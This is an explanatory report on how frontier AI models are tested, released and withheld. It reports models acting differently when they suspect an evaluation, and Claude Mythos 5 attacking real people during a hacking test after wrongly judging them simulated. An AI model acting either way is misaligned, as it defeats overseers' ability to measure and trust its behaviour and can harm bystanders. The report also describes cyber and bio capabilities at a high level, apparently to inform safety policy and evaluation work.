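Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may be unrepresentative, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

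A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving better because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of tests, underestimating the real rate by a factor of 25. If the suspicion didn't affect its behaviour, the tests would show the correct rate of 10%.

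Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. It found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), the company published little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the safety results may be biased but cannot correct for the bias.

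Models also make the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model thought nothing was real, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage.

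These problems mostly affect tests of how a model chooses to behave. They matter less for tests of knowledge, because a model can't fake knowledge it lacks. But a model that suspects it is being tested could still hide what it knows, so a high score is now stronger evidence of dangerous knowledge than a low score is of its absence.

### A few days and limited access

Outside testers can catch errors that a company misses or would prefer not to find. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they still usually get days rather than weeks to test a model. In an example it gives, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

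Most testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. They often cannot inspect its internal activity, train it further or check what the company has told them about it. If the usual safeguards are switched on, the model may refuse a task it can do, so testers may miss that ability. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access and more time to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. These changes would also take staff time and increase the risk of leaks, though they think companies can manage this with controls that other industries already use. They suggest matching access to the stakes, with basic access for a minor update and full access for a model much more capable than the last.

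The number of trials also limits what tests can show. If testers run 300 trials and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95% confident only that it happens less than 1% of the time. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still produce nearly a million cases daily. Testers would need about 300,000 trials without dangerous behaviour, in conditions that resemble real use, to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

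Outside evaluators' access has begun to improve. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. They can follow a model during development, so they need not start in the last few days before release. But a company that voluntarily chooses its evaluators can also end the arrangement.

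### Novices in the laboratory

Even a good test of knowledge may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model's help. The clearest evidence comes from virology. In April 2025, researchers led by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. Most specialists in a forecasting study had not expected a model to match a top team until years later.

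That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented much of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance and judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

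| Result | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps of a task. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so models could have made success less likely.

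So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect on its main result. Without a model, 6.6% finished. With groups of this size, the true rate with a model would have had to be about 22% for the researchers to have a good chance of finding a significant difference, so they would probably have missed a doubling.

The trial is nonetheless much better evidence about uplift than the virology questions, because it measured what people did. Its results make it unlikely that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers over a summer. They also suggest that the ability to answer hard questions was not the main thing these novices lacked. They may have needed hands-on practice, or may not have known which questions to ask. In a separate experiment, the American data company Scale AI and SecureBio found that novices with language models were about four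 times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices without them. In the trial, models seemed to help only a little with laboratory work.

The gap between the results does not show that the models were safe to release without safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern people with a basic technical background, who may be able to use advice that a complete beginner cannot. The trial did not include trained biologists, organised groups or people with years to practise. A small increase in the number of people who could succeed might matter if one success could kill thousands. By the time the results came out in early 2026, companies were already selling stronger models.

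Anthropic and OpenAI did not have these results when they made their decisions in May and July 2025. The results would have lowered the estimated chance of danger, perhaps enough that a developer would no longer have considered withholding the models. The chance would probably still have been high enough to justify classifiers that cost as little as Anthropic's.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same uncertainty, with slower procedures and less information. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", and the 2026 edition discussed it again. If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave society unprepared or make protection impossible.

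In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and other academics responded to the uncertainty with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They thought researchers disagreed too much about the risks for governments to choose well between competing laws. They asked for more research on marginal risk, more openness from developers, and systems to detect harm after release. They also wanted researchers to plan suitable responses to possible events in advance, such as a model gaining a particular ability. This would extend the if-then approach of the companies' frameworks to public policy.

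Replying in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence was indispensable but objected to making it a condition for regulation. Companies control most of the access to their models, so they influence which risks anyone can study. A high standard of proof would also lead governments to neglect harms that are gradual, hard to measure or unprecedented, because these leave less evidence than sudden, familiar ones. Casper and colleagues added that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s had called for more evidence to delay regulation.

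The historical comparison gives fair reason to question motives but is little evidence about whether AI's risks are real. An industry can ask for more research in bad faith even when the research is needed, and Bommasani and colleagues were mostly university researchers with no product to protect. The point about access is stronger, because if a government won't act without evidence that only the companies can produce, the companies can prevent regulation by producing little.

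Casper and colleagues therefore wanted the first regulations to make evidence easier to get. They listed 15 goals, including registering advanced models, requiring developers to document and report risks, giving outside researchers access, and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues wanted many of the same things. The two groups disagree mainly about rules that would restrict a model before anyone has demonstrated harm, and about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty until there is more evidence.

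The companies' experience poses a problem for a plan that waits for a defined event, because tests may not show whether the event has happened. Anthropic had written down what would count as a dangerous ability, tested for it repeatedly with full access to its own model, and still could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold. A government with less access would be no more certain. The plan would need to specify what to do when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic did when it required its staff to show that a model was far enough from a threshold.

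More research will not resolve every disagreement either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: those that come from a lack of scientific consensus, those where companies' practices conflict with established ways of managing risk, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. Better experiments can help with the first kind, but they can't determine how much risk a society should accept in return for a useful model.

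Legislators have so far agreed more readily on disclosure than on limits. California, New York and the European Union now require or expect the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic counts among the successes of its original policy. Developers still largely choose their own thresholds and decide how sure they must be that a model has not crossed them.

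## 2025: pressure for open models, and new ways of testing and delaying them

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). R1 did about as well as o1, a hosted model OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. Until then, people had mostly argued about whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models. After a Chinese company published the weights of a model close to the best, many Americans began to ask whose open models the world would use.

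### DeepSeek and three changes of position

The arrival of DeepSeek's app wiped about $1 trillion off the technology market, according to Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only*. Part of the shock was how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. The company said the computing for the final training run of R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, staff and earlier experiments.

R1 made American companies expect rivals to publish models as good as their own, which reduces the value of waiting to publish. This was a sound reason to worry less about publishing a model as capable as R1, but not a reason to publish a much better one. R1 was also not evidence that open weights are safe.

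Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his position within two weeks. When a Reddit user asked him on 31 January about releasing model weights, he replied that the company was discussing it and wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not OpenAI's highest priority. Less than two years earlier, Ilya Sutskever had predicted that everyone would soon see why publishing powerful AI made no sense.

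Altman cited no new finding about safety, and he probably changed his mind more because of competition than because of evidence. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, described OpenAI as fighting the impression that it was losing ground to Chinese rivals, while trying to improve its relations with Washington and reportedly preparing to raise a very large sum.

The American government moved in the same direction. In 2024 the NTIA had advised it not to restrict open weights, but to monitor them for danger. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told agencies to encourage open models. It argued that start-ups should not have to depend on a closed provider, and that some businesses and governments cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. It also expected open models to become world standards in some fields, and wanted those models to be American. *Can open-weight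 models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, notes that the government now saw "geostrategic value" in open models. The plan left the decision on each release to the developer.

The arguments about start-ups and sensitive data would apply to a good open model from any country, while the argument about world standards is about national interest. None of them concerns risk. Six days before the plan appeared, OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability. Official support for open weights was therefore growing just as the leading companies became less sure that their models were safe.

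Meta moved in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024. On 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A spokesperson said the company would keep releasing leading open models while also training closed ones.

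Zuckerberg's stated reason resembles Bostrom's view in 2017 that openness would do good at first and become more dangerous as AI improved. But Zuckerberg cited no test result, and Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta had released its Llama 4 models that April without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Llama 4 had also performed below expectations, and Meta was spending billions of dollars on a new laboratory. Both gave Meta a stronger commercial reason to keep its best model to itself, so his statement is weak evidence that the company had learned something new about the danger.

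### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, and the smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The company had postponed the release in July, citing safety.

Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that refusal rates measure only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. On one set of questions about biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy OpenAI retrained scored above the company's estimate for human experts.

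The team, all from OpenAI, therefore trained private copies of the larger model for harmful use in biology and hacking. They wanted to know what an attacker could do with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

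| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Ahead on some, about level on others |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking exercises | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on a whole network | Neither succeeded without help | Not compared |

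OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. The company judged the marginal risk to be small, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology.

OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with open rivals that it had not retrained, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. This supports its conclusion about biology. It made no such comparison for hacking, and relied on the fact that the best closed models were well below OpenAI's High threshold.

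The standard of comparison also rose during the testing. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better than DeepSeek R1 at the biology tasks. Then Moonshot and Alibaba released stronger models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports follow-up tests in which these models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss therefore added less risk than before, although the model itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High without any single large step, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

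OpenAI also asked METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. The reviewers could not stop the release, and Petropoulos and colleagues complain that the decision still rested on OpenAI's own framework, "a moving target", with no external oversight.

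### What such a test can bound

A test like this gives a lower bound on the worst case, because if OpenAI's staff could reach a certain level with gpt-oss, some attackers could too. The result is also a reasonable guide to the most that an attacker with similar methods and fewer resources could have achieved in August 2025. Later attackers could achieve more, because the weights will still be available when methods improve.

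Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have fallen short. Their training material was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools. They also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Repeated attempts would also help an attacker. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could keep going after that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

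OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss if better tools later raised its scores as much as they had raised GPT-4's. A developer that wants to allow for such gains has to leave a margin below the threshold, and nobody knows how large it should be. The margin in biology was small, because gpt-oss performed close to o3 and OpenAI already treated a newer model as High.

Since the release, people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. OpenAI had assumed this would happen when it made its decision, so it does not count against that decision. The more serious problem is that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

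### Using the time before an ability spreads

If open models keep improving, one will eventually pass the thresholds that gpt-oss did not. One response is to try to keep dangerous abilities away from the wrong people permanently, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, opposed this in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She recommends making the most of what she calls "adaptation buffers", which she considers a more realistic and less authoritarian approach.

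An adaptation buffer is the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. It ends sooner or later because training costs fall and other developers catch up. Preventing that would require ever closer control over who may own computers and what they do with them. In Toner's view, society should spend the buffer preparing. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued similarly that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

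Arrow and Fisher's planner waits to learn, but an adaptation buffer is useful even if everyone already knows that the AI model is dangerous, because it gives people time to improve their defenses.

It also suggests how long a delay should be. Suppose a hosted model first shows a dangerous ability in January, and an open model would normally match it 12 months later. If defenders need 18 months to prepare, they will be exposed for six months, and holding back the open model for that long would cover the gap. Holding it back for three years would add little protection and keep it from honest users for much longer. If nobody is preparing, even a long delay will only postpone the harm.

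But nobody controls the length of the buffer. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Five months is long enough for a software company to repair a flaw, but not for a country to build up its defences against pandemics. Some of the buffer also passes before anyone acts, since a developer may need months to establish that a model has the ability. Some preparation can start before then. For instance, the White House plan called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

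### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against later risks

In July 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered what would happen if the preparation came too late. He asked whether it would be bad, on balance, to publish a model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

He estimated that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which only well-protected closed models had the ability. Most of those deaths would come from a small chance of a disaster. He thought open models would add somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he took to have killed 30 million people. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so his total also depends on a larger increase or on worse pandemics. He called the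 estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many capable people would try.

Greenblatt valued this loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought release was probably better on balance, because he worried more about people losing control of far more powerful AI. Open weights let outside researchers do safety work that they cannot do through a hosted service, and an open model also makes the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average.

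With those figures, 20% of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open release would save more lives than it took if it reduced the later danger by more than one part in 16,000. For someone who expected AI to kill 0.1% of people, the reduction would have to exceed one part in 80. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. It also depends on whether open weights reduce that danger at all, and Greenblatt acknowledged that they might increase it by helping outsiders build more powerful systems.

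He did not recommend publishing such models. He described the harm as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thought a company would be acting aggressively if it made this choice itself instead of leaving it to a legitimate and impartial body. He advised only that people who mainly fear a loss of control should not campaign against these releases. He expected to change his mind once models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new weapons, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

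The case for release would also be weaker if companies gave safety researchers deeper access to closed models, as Shevlane had proposed in 2022. That access would provide much of the benefit Greenblatt hoped for without the deaths that release could cause.

### Training a model without the dangerous knowledge

Greenblatt wanted developers of such models to at least remove dangerous virology from the training data, and guessed that this might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. A month later, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published the most thorough open test of the idea, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

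Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary data, and the others from data filtered to remove most documents on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On tests of dangerous knowledge that didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

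The researchers then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models were still well behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. Filtering therefore gives much better protection than training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the weights.

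O'Brien and colleagues did not consider filtering enough. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and a serious attacker could use far more computing power. They thought the text for such attacks might be harder to obtain than the computing power, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also failed when they gave the model a document containing the answer, because the model could read and use it. A second defence helped with that problem, but none of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with such documents.

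OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The two results are compatible, because a model may still learn a fact it sees half as often, and a large model may work out some of what it never saw. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not competitive even with others of their size, so the study does not show that filtering works on the models people worry about.

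In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. That overstated the evidence, since further training did improve the models' scores. In the autumn of 2026, the paper's lead author, O'Brien (2026), worried that it had presented too optimistic a picture. O'Brien had given too little weight to attacks that supply the missing information, because the chatbots of 2025 added little for someone who already had that information. Models that can carry out long pieces of work add much more. O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and wants developers to invest heavily in defences that attackers cannot remove with further training.

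Moonshot's experience supports the warning. In October 2026 the company said it had removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still did better than the company's previous model. General programming skill is useful for hacking, so a developer probably cannot remove hacking ability without damaging programming ability, whereas rare facts about viruses are easier to leave out.

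### Tiers of release

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote a proposal for tiered release that combined testing, restricted access and preparation. They reissued it in February 2026. Most models would remain open. A model above a danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, as a download or in a closed test environment. If developers could not show that a model was safe to release, they would not release it. Government institutes and experts in fields such as biology would set the thresholds, so that companies could not choose their own.

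The proposal addresses an inconsistency. In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of biological risk. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. The higher score does not mean that R1 was equally dangerous in biology, but nobody had given both models the same biological test and made the release of each depend on the result.

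One objection is that the tiers depend on how well the tests measure danger. Suppose a model may be open if it scores below 80 on a test of dangerous ability. It scores 70, and the developer publishes it. A year later, better methods raise the same model's score to 85. A hosted model could move to a stricter tier, but this one can't because it has already been published. If the regulator lowers the limit to 60 to allow for such increases, it will also restrict some models that never become dangerous.

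Experts may also disagree about where the limits belong. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without human expertise. But the RAND report, which examined general language models and found them close to expert level, was much more urgent in tone than the National Academies report, which concentrated on specialised design tools. A regulator might keep watching or already restrict downloads, depending on which report it relied on.

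Özcan and colleagues accept that tiers cannot guarantee safety and expect the tiers to change as safeguards improve. Since open release cannot be undone, it makes sense to start with the stricter tier when test results are unclear. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Seger and colleagues wanted in 2023. This approach would work only if developers in other countries accepted the same tiers.

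## April to June 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview and gives defenders first access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. In 2025, Helen Toner had recommended using the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it. Anthropic was now trying this on a large scale, and figures on its progress were available within weeks.

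### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker usually finds a vulnerability, a flaw in the program, and then builds an exploit, a working way to use that flaw to crash the machine or take it over. In March, Anthropic had described its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that this had changed. The team, all from Anthropic, had asked Opus 4.6 to build exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The target was a test version of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of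 the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's machine.

The new model also found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning.

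Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming will also make it much better at hacking, even without intending to.

The UK's AISI tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

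The simulated network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. It completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

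### Why Anthropic withheld it, and who received it

Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compared the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Attackers used fuzzers too, but the tools are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might gain more during the transition if developers released such models carelessly. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

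Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses. It planned to first test new ones on a weaker model from its Opus series. OpenAI had similarly used small versions of GPT-2 as a trial for the largest, but Anthropic was testing its safeguards and could still change them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the terms of early access. Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which they could use to examine their own software and open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups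 and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because a successful attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors mostly missing from the first group.

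Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. The roughly 200 organisations in the project would be 0.1% of that group even if it numbered only 200,000. Choosing partners one at a time could protect widely used software but could not provide tools to everyone with a network to defend.

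### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

The most detailed public results came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the new total "an extraordinary number".

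A later post, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), rated 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, but an attacker would usually need to combine it with others to get through Firefox's several layers of defence. Mozilla's engineers saw the model repeatedly try and fail to escape the sandbox by a route that they had closed in an earlier redesign. They also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

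Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and many worked long days.

Few open-source projects can call on a hundred people. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports the status of that work as of 22 May.

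| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they had patched 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, or 6%. The rates were low partly because many reports were only weeks old, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code did much better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

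By then, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and others' software. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired, and a list of such flaws would be valuable to a thief. So early access had helped defenders find many flaws, but outside the large companies it had done much less to protect software.

### Doubts about the claims and the choice of partners

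On 7 April, outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic said, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document is published, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This can prove that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw it describes is serious.

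Outsiders could check some claims immediately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up OpenBSD's fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Mozilla later published a sample of its reports. By the end of May, there was good evidence that the model found many real flaws.

The evidence on how serious the flaws were is weaker. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the May figures, only 62% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical kept that rating after people checked them. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since the April one was not limited to the top ratings, but the May one was larger. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier thought there was "something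 fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details.

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience partly supports him. Its engineers had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6, and they improved their own methods as the models improved, so the jump from 22 to 271 exaggerates the difference between the two models. Anthropic itself advised organisations without access to start searching with public models, which it thought could find hundreds of flaws in a typical company's software.

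But Anthropic had withheld the model mainly because of its ability to exploit flaws, so a cheaper model that can find the same flaws does not resolve that concern. Epoch AI treated finding and exploiting flaws separately, gathered about fifteen tests of hacking skill, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

A better objection is that Anthropic did not have the advance to itself for long. AISI had estimated in February that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, with safeguards. If those safeguards were good enough, Anthropic could perhaps have released Mythos Preview sooner with similar ones. If they were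 not, attackers could already get much of what Anthropic was holding back. Either way, withholding Mythos Preview was less useful in May than on 7 April.

The choice of partners raised a question of fairness. Most of the launch partners were very large companies, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had invested in Anthropic or announced plans to. Starting with them made sense because when Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, but these repairs do less for a hospital that needs to examine its own network. The partners also had early use of an unusually good general-purpose model that their competitors could not buy, although Anthropic provided it for defensive work.

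Some suspected Anthropic, as others had suspected OpenAI in 2019, of using secrecy as a form of advertising. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified this time. Anthropic had not kept quiet about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that the company published a 244-page description of it, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling. Withholding the model may also have cost Anthropic less revenue than it seems, because the company was short of computing power. In June it still could not promise subscribers unlimited use of the model's successor.

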